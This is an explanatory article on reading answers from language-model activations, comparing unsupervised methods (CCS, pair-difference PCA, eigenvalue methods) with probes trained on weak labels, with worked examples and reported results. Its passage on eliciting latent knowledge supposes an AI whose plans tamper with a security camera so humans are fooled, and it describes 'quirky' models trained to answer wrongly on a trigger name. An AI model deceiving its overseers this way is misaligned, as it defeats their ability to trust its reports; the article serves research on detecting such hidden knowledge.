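# Finding answers in a model's activations: unsupervised directions compared with probes trained on weak labels

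## Reading answers from activations, with and without labels

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network processes the text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers have found that they can often recover the answer to a question from activations, even when the model's printed answer is wrong. One approach uses no labeled answers and looks for the structure that a true/false distinction should leave in the activations. The other fits a classifier to the activations using labels from an imperfect source, such as people who get hard questions wrong.

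A model's printed answer can be a poor guide to what the network has computed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered YES every time. Half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers gave no information about which ones were. A simple classifier that read the activations at one layer scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, on logical structures absent from its training data.

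The same experiment gives a reason for caution, because most of the "hidden" answer was already in the model's output numbers. Before it prints a word, the model computes one number for YES and another for NO. The gap between them ranked valid above invalid about 89% of the time, even though the number for YES was always higher. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's advantage over this gap shrank to less than one percentage point. How much the activations add evidently depends on the task. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a larger difference for factual questions. In three models, scores from the internals ranked answers better than any score based on outputs, with an average relative advantage of 40%.

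### One question and one probe

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Are cats mammals?" When a model processes this question, we can record its activation at the last token in some layer. If the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, the activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that same space. Projecting the activation onto the direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) gives a single number, the score. If true statements score high along some direction and false ones score low, that direction is enough to answer yes-no questions.

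A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input while the model's own weights stay frozen. The probes here are all linear and have the form

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation, $\theta$ the direction, $b$ an offset, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only $\theta$ and $b$. A linear probe can do little more than weight and add numbers that are already there, so when it succeeds, the model had probably computed something close to the answer, or at least something that goes along with it. According to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell carried the idea over to the truth of statements in 2023.

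### The contrast pair and its normalisation

Many of the methods start from a contrast pair, which is the same question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. The methods are meant to isolate the difference in truth, but the difference in wording is probably much larger in the raw activations.

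Burns and colleagues deal with the wording by averaging. They collect the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract their mean, then do the same, separately, for all the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are question $i$ with "Yes" and "No" attached, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the means for the "Yes" and "No" versions. They also rescale the activations, which matters less. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same pairs and subtraction.

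The effect appears in an invented example where each activation consists of two numbers. The first tracks the answer word and the second tracks truth. The example also adds a second question, whose answer is "no".

| Text | Activation | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
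| Is 22+59=237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The mean "Yes" activation is (5, 0) and the mean "No" activation is (−5, 0). The pair difference is the normalised "Yes" activation minus the normalised "No" activation, which is (0, 2) for the cats example and (0, −2) for the sum example. Without normalisation, the differences would be (10, 2) and (10, −2), which mostly reflect the answer word.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if two groups of points have the same mean, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. A linear classifier's average loss is never lower than it would be if every point sat at its group's mean. If the means are equal, all the points would then coincide, and the classifier could only make a constant guess. After the subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" groups both have mean zero, so the theorem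 applies to classifying points by answer word.

However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that when the means are equal, some linear scores can still be informative, as measured by how well they rank pairs of examples. The subtraction also removes only the average effect of the answer word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) works through a case in which the effect of "Yes" versus "No" varies with another feature of the text, so part of the wording difference remains after the subtraction.

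The mix of answers matters too. Suppose nine questions in ten have the answer yes. In the toy example, the truth entry now has a mean of 0.8 among the "Yes" texts and −0.8 among the "No" texts, and the pair difference for the cats shrinks from 2 to 0.4. If every answer is yes, the difference shrinks to zero, because the normalisation has removed the truth along with the word. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answers in their datasets.

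### When people cannot supply the right labels

Finding a direction is routine when every question has a correct label. Correct labels are hard to get here because people would like to use these methods on questions they cannot answer reliably themselves. A probe that fits their labels may learn their mistakes.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts and asked which post in each pair a man had written. The annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and only 53.8% of the pairs meant for training. A language model reached 80% using labels that the researchers' algorithm had elicited from the model itself, with no human input, and it reached the same accuracy with the true labels. Their method prompts or retrains the whole model and fits no probe, but the result is still relevant to probes because human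 labels would have limited the model's accuracy on this task.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name. It describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond and is built around a network that predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The picture would look fine to any human viewer, but the network's internal computation would have to reflect the tampering to predict the picture. Suppose that engineers train an add-on to answer questions about the scene, using only situations that people understand. One add-on that fits the training data translates the network's information into answers. Another works out what a person watching the video would say. The two fit equally well if the human labels are all correct, but the second fits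 better if the labels contain even one mistake.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers to the two members of each contrast pair. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used flawed labels instead. They trained large models on the answers of much smaller ones and measured how far the large models outperformed the smaller ones.

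### Noisy labels and easy labels

A weak label is a label from an imperfect source, and a source can be imperfect in two ways that call for separate treatment.

Errors in noisy labels can be random, as when an annotator's attention slips, or they can follow a rule. Errors that follow a rule are more dangerous because a probe can learn the rule. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces such errors on purpose. In its addition task, the wrong labels mark a sum as true when its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 25 = 47 counts as true and 12 + 25 = 37 as false. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the wrong label is "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". A human annotator could plausibly take the same shortcut, and an activation may well encode the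 presence of "not" as clearly as it encodes the right answer.

Easy labels are correct, so a probe has no errors to copy, but they exist only for easy examples. Several directions can separate those examples perfectly and then disagree on the hard ones, which is the same tie between translator and imitator as before. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. For sums, they measure difficulty by the size of the smaller number. Canavan and colleagues use a wider gap between easy and hard, training a probe on comparisons of which number is larger and testing it on worked solutions to school mathematics problems.

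Noisy labels and easy labels can overlap in practice, since people make most of their mistakes on hard questions. Removing the hard questions turns noisy labels into easy ones, but the probe is then never trained on the questions of most interest.

### AUROC and performance gap recovered

Two measures recur in this literature. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random true example scores above a random false one. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

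AUROC doesn't depend on where the cut between "true" and "false" falls. Adding 10 to all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83, although with a cut at 0.5 everything would now be classified as true. This is why the model that Villuri and colleagues tested could be right half the time while its internal scores ranked the conclusions well.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the ranking is informative but reversed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that reach near-perfect AUROC on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 fall to an AUROC near 0, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. The training labels were all correct but covered too narrow a set of statements.

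A probe's AUROC is hard to judge on its own. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues for comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In the logic experiment, word overlap between premises and conclusion reaches an AUROC of 0.76 without access to the model. The probe's 0.96 is still a large gain over that floor, though smaller than its gain over chance (0.5).

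Performance gap recovered (PGR) applies similar reasoning to weak supervision. Burns and colleagues introduced it in the weak-to-strong paper as the share of the distance between a weak floor and a strong ceiling that a method closes. With AUROC as the underlying measure, it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

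Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. Their floor is a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels, which has an average AUROC of 0.53 on hard questions. Their ceiling is a probe fitted to the correct labels in Alice's prompts, which has an average of 0.87. They report a PGR of 0.75 for their best method, which would correspond to covering 75% of the 0.34 gap and reaching an AUROC of 0.785.

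PGR becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. On a dataset about authors, both values round to 0.64, and the PGRs range from −23.80 for CCS trained on examples of every difficulty to 5.38 for the mean-difference direction. Neither number is a good measure of the probes' performance. Averages over many datasets are worth checking for cases like this.

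### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing the accuracy of an unlabelled method with that of a labelled one is not enough to show whether labels help, because the two can also use different activations. Mallen and colleagues point out that CCS uses activations from the token of the attached answer, whereas an ordinary supervised probe uses those from the last token of the question. In their results, with labels from the same source, logistic regression recovers 0.68 of the gap on the question's last token and 0.75 on contrast pairs. An unlabelled probe on contrast pairs would also have this advantage, which could be mistaken for a benefit of not using labels.

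A fair comparison also needs classifiers of the same form. Burns and colleagues use logistic regression as a ceiling, but it takes the two activations of a pair side by side, so it has twice as many weights as CCS, which applies one direction to both. Canavan and colleagues come closer to this because all their linear probes, labelled and unlabelled, score a question by projecting the difference between its two activations onto a single direction.

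When methods use the same activations, form of classifier and test questions, a difference in accuracy comes from the signal used to choose the direction. CCS looks for a direction that makes its predictions for the two answers in a pair confident and opposite. Pair-difference PCA, the other main unlabelled method, takes the direction in which the pair differences vary most. A mean-difference direction runs from the average activation of the examples labelled false to the average of those labelled true, and logistic regression picks the direction that best predicts the labels. These last two can choose different directions from the same labels, so a comparison between noisy, easy and correct labels should also use one fitting rule. A probe fitted to correct labels under that rule then shows roughly how much accuracy the activations allow, and the gap between it and another probe shows how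 much accuracy is lost to the weaker signal.

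## Directions found without labels

Searching for the right direction without labels requires another way to tell a good probe from a bad one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the logical rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to the same question. Burns and colleagues trained a probe to minimize a loss that measures how far its outputs are from obeying this rule.

### Training a CCS probe

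CCS applies the same linear probe, with direction $\theta$ and offset $b$, to both normalised activations of pair $i$:

$$p_i^+ = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+) + b), \qquad p_i^- = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-) + b).$$

Burns and colleagues interpret these as the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Exactly one of the texts is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss is the squared distance from that:

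$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2.$$

A useless probe can reach a consistency loss of zero. If $\theta$ and $b$ are both zero, every text gets a probability of 0.5 and every pair adds up to 1. To block this solution, Burns and colleagues add a confidence loss:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2.$$

The confidence loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and it approaches zero only if at least one of them does. It has a useless solution of its own, since a very negative offset pushes both probabilities towards zero for every pair. The two probabilities then add up to almost 0 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is close to its maximum. CCS minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs.

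In the toy example about cats, normalisation left the "Yes" text at (0, 1) and the "No" text at (0, −1). Suppose that partway through training the probe has $\theta = (0, 2)$ and $b = 0.4$. The "Yes" text then scores 2 × 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the "No" text scores 2 × (−1) + 0.4 = −1.6. Applying $\sigma$ to these scores gives 0.917 and 0.168. The table compares this probe with four others on the same pair.

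| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = (0, 0), b = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| θ = (0, 0), b = −10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| θ = (0, 2), b = 0.4 | 0.917 | 0.168 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| θ = (0, 2), b = 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| θ = (0, 4), b = 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

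The last two probes give the same answer to every question, but the one with the longer $\theta$ has a much lower loss. In this example, the loss would keep falling as $\theta$ grew. In practice, training stops after a set number of passes through the data, and Burns and colleagues used 1,000.

The confidence loss also has a small bias toward low probabilities. If a probe gives both members of a pair the same probability $q$, the total loss is $(2q-1)^2 + q^2$, which is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, 0.40 at $q = 0.6$ and lowest, at 0.20, when $q = 0.4$. Nothing about truth makes two probabilities of 0.4 better than two of 0.6. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) removed this bias in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by making the loss symmetric.

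Training begins from a random $\theta$ of length 1 and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ in small steps that lower the loss. Different starting points can lead to different final directions, so Burns and colleagues train ten probes and keep the one with the lowest loss. This choice requires no labels because the loss is computed without them, but the probe with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate.

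To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\right).$$

The probe from the middle row of the table gives the question about cats a score of (0.917 + 0.832)/2, or about 0.87, so the answer is yes. The two activations are swapped for the sum 22+59=237, so it scores about 0.13 and the answer is no. Reversing $\theta$ (with $b = 0$) would leave the loss unchanged but flip every answer, so something other than the loss must determine which end of the axis means "true".

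Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that this prediction step is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p_i^+$ is larger than $p_i^-$. Both come from the same increasing function and the same offset, so this happens exactly when

$$\theta \cdot \left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right) > 0.$$

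The offset cancels, so the answer depends only on the difference within the pair. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 gets the answer "yes" even though the probe scores both texts as probably true. Fry and colleagues therefore recommend against treating the outputs as probabilities. They tested CCS on yes-no reading questions with UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder probe was much more confident than the decoder probe, but it was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

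### The direction in which pairs differ most

If only the pair difference matters for the answer, it makes sense to look for structure in the differences themselves. Burns and colleagues expect truth to account for much of the variation among them, and pair-difference PCA takes this literally. Writing $d_i$ for the difference of pair $i$, it picks the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w \cdot d_i)^2.$$

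This is the variance of the projected differences, because normalisation has made their average zero. In the toy example, all of this variance lies along the truth entry. The sign of each pair's projection determines its answer. Standard linear algebra computes the direction exactly, so the method needs no training loss or random starting point.

Burns and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. Doubling a network's activations along some direction and halving the next layer's weights on them would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but quadruple the variance along that direction. Their alternative, bimodal salience search, is unaffected by such rescaling. It looks for a direction along which the projected differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero, by minimising the variance within the groups divided by the total variance.

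PCA and bimodal salience search can select different directions. Suppose four differences project to −3, −1, 1 and 3 along one direction and to −2, −1.8, 1.8 and 2 along another. The variances are 5 and 3.62, so PCA selects the first direction, where the values are evenly spread. The ratio that bimodal salience search minimises is 0.4 for the first direction and less than 0.01 for the second, so it selects the second, where the values form two clear groups. However, this search, like CCS, requires gradual optimisation from random starting points.

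K-means is another standard way to find groups. It places two centres among the data, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The border between the groups is flat and perpendicular to the line joining the centres, so k-means effectively chooses a direction too. Farquhar and colleagues applied k-means, PCA and CCS to contrast pairs in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, running each method with 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). At the layer they studied, k-means and PCA performed well and varied less between seeds than CCS.

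### How variance combines confidence and consistency

PCA has no term for consistency or confidence, so it may seem surprising that it can replace CCS. The explanation lies in an identity about variance. Fix a direction $w$, and let $X$ be the score of a pair's "Yes" activation along it and $Y$ the score of the "No" activation. Both scores average to zero over the dataset because of the normalisation, so

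$$\begin{aligned}\text{Var}(X-Y) &= E[(X-Y)^2] \\ &= E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] \\ &= \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y).\end{aligned}$$

The two variances are large when scores are far from zero, which is roughly what confidence means here. The covariance is negative when $X$ and $Y$ tend to have opposite signs, so subtracting it raises the total. Maximising the variance of the differences therefore favours directions along which the members of a pair get large, opposite scores. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the average, while pairs with scores of 0 and 0 or 1 and 1 contribute nothing. The CCS losses block these same two kinds of useless solution.

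PCA matches CCS only loosely, for two reasons. First, the function $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, so the CCS objective improves very little when a score rises from 5 to 10, whereas the squared score in PCA quadruples. A few pairs with extreme scores can therefore strongly influence PCA. Second, in PCA, confidence can make up for inconsistency. A pair with scores of 3 and 1 contributes (3 − 1)² = 4, the same as a pair with scores of 1 and −1, even though 3 and 1 are on the same side of zero.

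### The contribution of the contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues compared the accuracy of these methods over ten datasets and five models. CCS averaged 71.2%, bimodal salience search 69.8% and pair-difference PCA 69.2%. Emmons argued in 2023 that most of CCS's accuracy must therefore come from the contrast pairs, since ordinary unsupervised methods do almost as well when given the same pairs. Farquhar and colleagues cite this argument and write that their own experiments largely agree with it.

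Guessing already gives 50%, so the percentages make the methods look slightly closer than they are. PCA keeps 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing. The averages also exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS reached 77.6% and PCA 58.9%. However, in another table in the same paper, for the same setting, PCA scores 70.1% and bimodal salience search 70.2%, so a gap of a point or two is hardly decisive.

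Emmons also suggested, but did not test, that the remaining gap might come from the offset $b$, which CCS has and the variance-based methods lack. Fry and colleagues found that the offset cancels out of the final prediction, so it does not give CCS an adjustable cut-off that PCA lacks. The offset could still affect which $\theta$ the training arrives at.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes without an offset on Llama-2-7b, which gives some indirect evidence on whether the offset explains the gap between CCS and PCA. With activations taken at the answer word, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other on five of the nine datasets, and both were almost always right on most of those five. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the median CCS probe reached 86% and PCA 77%. A gap can evidently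 exist without an offset, though the offset may still have played a role in the older models.

Fry and colleagues' measurements support Emmons's main point, but they also show that the choice between PCA and CCS, which both rely on contrast pairs, can matter a great deal on a particular dataset. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, PCA scored slightly higher than CCS, at 73.1% against 71.1%. The individual results differed far more. CCS scored 50.0% and PCA 82.5% on news topics with the model DeBERTa, while CCS scored 94.0% and PCA 76.8% on Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder.

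### Separation and shared movement

Fry and colleagues wanted to know what CCS was optimising in geometric terms. Their midpoint-displacement loss uses a direction of length 1 and two quantities. One is how far apart the members of a pair are along the direction, and the other is how far their midpoint is from zero. In the notation used above, their loss is

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,E[(X-Y)^2] + \lambda\,E[(X+Y)^2],$$

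where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Exactly opposite scores have a midpoint at zero, so the second term measures inconsistency.

With $\lambda = 0$, the loss contains only the separation term, and minimising it is the same as pair-difference PCA. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the midpoint term gets more weight. Fry and colleagues searched for the $\lambda$ that gave directions most similar to those of CCS, and the best values were all between 0.90 and 0.99. By this measure, CCS puts much more weight on consistency than PCA does. At $\lambda = 0.98$, for example, the loss is negative only along directions where $E[(X+Y)^2]$ is less than about a fiftieth of $E[(X-Y)^2]$.

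The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The midpoint-displacement directions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the CCS directions, which is high given that CCS directions from different random starts averaged only 0.78 with each other. PCA directions had a similarity of 0.17 to CCS directions. Methods with similar accuracy can thus find very different directions, perhaps because the pairs hardly vary along many dimensions of the activations, so moving $\theta$ along those dimensions changes few answers.

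When Fry and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for accuracy instead, the new loss averaged 75.6%, more than four percentage points above CCS. But they used correct labels to choose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset and model, so this result was not achieved without labels. The best values of $\lambda$ tended to be near 0 or 1, and no single value suited every dataset.

### Consistency relative to variance

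Schouten and Bloem tested whether the confidence loss does more than block the solution in which every probability is 0.5. If it doesn't, other ways of blocking that solution should work equally well. A probe can reach that solution if $\theta$ has zero length or points in a direction in which the training activations don't vary. The researchers therefore fixed the length of $\theta$ at 1, removed all such directions from the data, and trained probes on the consistency loss alone.

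On five datasets where full CCS was 87% to 100% accurate, probes trained on the consistency loss alone were 60% to 70% accurate. Blocking both routes to the useless solution gave 58% to 74%, while training on the confidence loss alone gave 81% to 100%. The confidence loss was clearly doing more than preventing the useless solution, which was its original purpose.

Schouten and Bloem attribute this to variance. If $\theta$ has a fixed length, the probabilities can only get close to 0 or 1 when $\theta$ points where the activations have large projections, so the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions of high variance. On movie reviews, they compared the learned directions with the principal components of the activations, which are axes ordered from most variance to least. Directions learned from the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first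 component, while those learned from the consistency loss alone had almost no overlap with the first few.

Variance helps because consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where scores barely vary. Suppose a pair has scores of 0.01 and 0.008 along one direction. The probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.5020, which add up to almost exactly 1, so the consistency loss is about 0.00002. Along another direction, the scores are 3 and −2, the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.119, and the consistency loss is about 0.005, some 250 times larger. Minimizing the consistency loss would favor the first direction, even though the two members' scores there are on the same side of zero and barely differ.

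Relative consistency fixes this by comparing the sum of the scores with their size. One way is to take the ratio

$$\frac{(X+Y)^2}{X^2+Y^2},$$

which is 0 for exactly opposite scores and 2 for identical ones. It is 1.98 for the pair with scores of 0.01 and 0.008 and 0.08 for the pair with scores of 3 and −2, so the order is now the right one. In Schouten and Bloem's view, the confidence loss is an imperfect substitute for this comparison. It steers CCS away from directions with little variance, but it also favours high variance when the wanted feature is less prominent.

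### Solving for the direction directly

Relative consistency has a practical advantage because finding the best direction becomes an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a symmetric matrix $M$, the unit vector $w$ that maximises $w^\top M w$ is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software finds without a random starting point.

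Schouten and Bloem give one version that uses the ratio and another that uses a difference. The difference version is easier to follow, because

$$(X+Y)^2 - (X^2 + Y^2) = 2XY.$$

The best direction is the one that makes the average of $XY$ as negative as possible, so that the two members of a pair get opposite scores. The matrix for this problem is

$$M = -\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\,\tilde\phi(x_i^-)^\top + \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\,\tilde\phi(x_i^+)^\top\right).$$

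Starting from pair differences instead of sums leads to the same set of eigenvectors.

The average of $XY$ is the covariance from the variance identity, so the new method is pair-difference PCA without the two variance terms. It also fits into Fry and colleagues' family of losses. Expanding the squares in their formula gives

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (2\lambda - 1)\left(\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y)\right) + 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y),$$

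and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance terms disappear. The pair with scores of 3 and 1, which PCA could not distinguish from the pair with scores of 1 and −1, now counts against a direction while the other pair counts in its favour.

With activations taken at the full stop after the answer, PCA was 51% accurate on statements about which country a city is in, while the eigenvalue method was 99% accurate. On Amazon reviews, PCA was 53% accurate and the eigenvalue method 93%. PCA's second component was 97% accurate on the cities and 92% on the reviews, so an accurate direction was present, but another direction had more variance. PCA did not have this problem on these datasets when activations were taken at the answer word.

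### Variation between random seeds

The eigenvalue method gives the same direction every time, apart from its sign, while the direction CCS finds can change from run to run. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with 30 random seeds on each dataset to see how much the results varied. The table gives percentage accuracies for some of their datasets. EntailmentBank involves judging whether a conclusion follows from given facts, and COPA involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

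| Dataset and token | CCS, worst seed | CCS, median | CCS, best seed | Pair-difference PCA | Eigenvalue method (difference version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer word | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI, answer word | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| COPA, answer word | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 |

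The eigenvalue method matches CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS is stable. When CCS varies across seeds, the eigenvalue method scores between the best and worst seeds, and slightly below the median on EntailmentBank and SNLI. Its benefit is therefore reliability more than accuracy. A researcher who runs CCS once on SNLI could get a probe that is right 90% of the time or one that is no better than guessing, and without labels could not test which one it was.

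The eigenvalues also help explain why the seeds disagree. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the largest eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues for SNLI are more even. Schouten and Bloem consistently found this more even spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, which suggests that the pairs in those datasets differ in several features and that CCS finds different features from different starting points.

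One item in COPA gives the sentence "The host served dinner to his guests" and asks which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The options differ in both plausibility and pleasantness. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector and found that it separated bad events from good ones. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best CCS seed. Someone without labels would have to inspect the examples, as they did, to know which eigenvector to use.

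Several eigenvectors can be useful when a dataset deliberately varies more than one feature. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true without any negation, and the third tracked the negation itself.

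Work on newer models has mostly kept the original CCS loss. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) adds measures of how a CCS probe's outputs change when a statement is negated, but it keeps the same training objective and averages the results of ten runs. Results still vary randomly between runs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of a held-out set of factual questions correctly. The other 30 fell short even though the model's middle layer was known to represent factual truth reliably.

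Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS also varied considerably from layer to layer. Even with the best layer and the better of the two signs, it reached 67% on school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (comparisons between assistant answers).

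## Why unlabelled methods find the most salient feature

An unlabelled method has no information about which difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts is truth. CCS, PCA and similar methods reward any direction that clearly separates the two texts in each pair. If several features do this, the methods tend to find the one with the most variance. In COPA, the two options also differed in pleasantness, and the eigenvalue method ranked pleasantness first. A property like this, which a probe could track instead of the wanted answer, is a rival feature.

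### Measuring salience

The salience of a feature is the variance of the data along that feature's direction. For pair differences, it is the average squared projection onto a unit vector $w$, which is the quantity PCA maximises. Dividing it by the total variance gives the share of variance along $w$, which is easier to compare between layers but doesn't change which direction has the highest salience. Laurito and colleagues also define a salient feature as a direction with high variance.

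Salience depends on the dataset as well as on the model. If the answer to every question is yes, normalisation reduces the salience of truth to zero, however clearly the model represents it. Salience also depends on whether we measure variance among activations or among pair differences. The topic of a question may account for much of the variance among activations, but both members of a pair share it, so it mostly cancels in the difference.

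A feature can have low salience and still be easy to read from the activations. With activations taken at the full stop, the answer lay along the second principal component for the cities and Amazon reviews datasets. For a dataset of comparisons, Schouten and Bloem found the answer only along the fourth component, which was 94% accurate, while the first three were 52% to 56% accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues use the looser word "prominent" for whatever feature a method's built-in preferences favour. If that were the whole definition, the claim that unlabelled methods find the most prominent feature would be trivially true. Variance is a better definition because we can measure it before running the method, so the claim could turn out to be false. The claim is true by construction for PCA but only a tendency for CCS, since different random seeds can find different features in the same data.

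### A model with two features

A small model shows how a method can miss an answer that is plainly in the data. Suppose that each pair difference is

$$d = t\,u + 3s\,v + \text{noise},$$

where $t$ is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and $s$ is +1 or −1 according to a rival feature. The two are independent and each value is equally likely. The directions $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

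The signal varies only along $u$, with variance 1, and $v$, with variance 9. The noise adds 0.25 in every direction. PCA therefore returns $v$. The sign of the projection onto $v$ almost always matches the rival but matches the truth only 50% of the time. A probe pointing along $u$ would be right 97.7% of the time, because the noise would have to exceed two standard deviations in the wrong direction to flip the sign.

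The table shows what happens as a probe turns from $u$ towards $v$.

| Angle from $u$ | Variance along the probe | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.25 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 10° | 1.49 | 91.1% | 58.8% |
| 18.4° | 2.05 | 75% | 75% |
| 45° | 5.25 | 50.1% | 99.9% |
| 90° | 9.25 | 50% | almost 100% |

The variance rises steadily while the accuracy on truth falls. More unlabelled data would not help, since it would only bring the PCA direction closer to $v$. A small change in the model can also switch the direction PCA returns. If the 3 in the model were 0.9, PCA would return $u$ (given enough data) and be right 97.7% of the time, but if it were 1.1, PCA would return $v$ and do no better than guessing.

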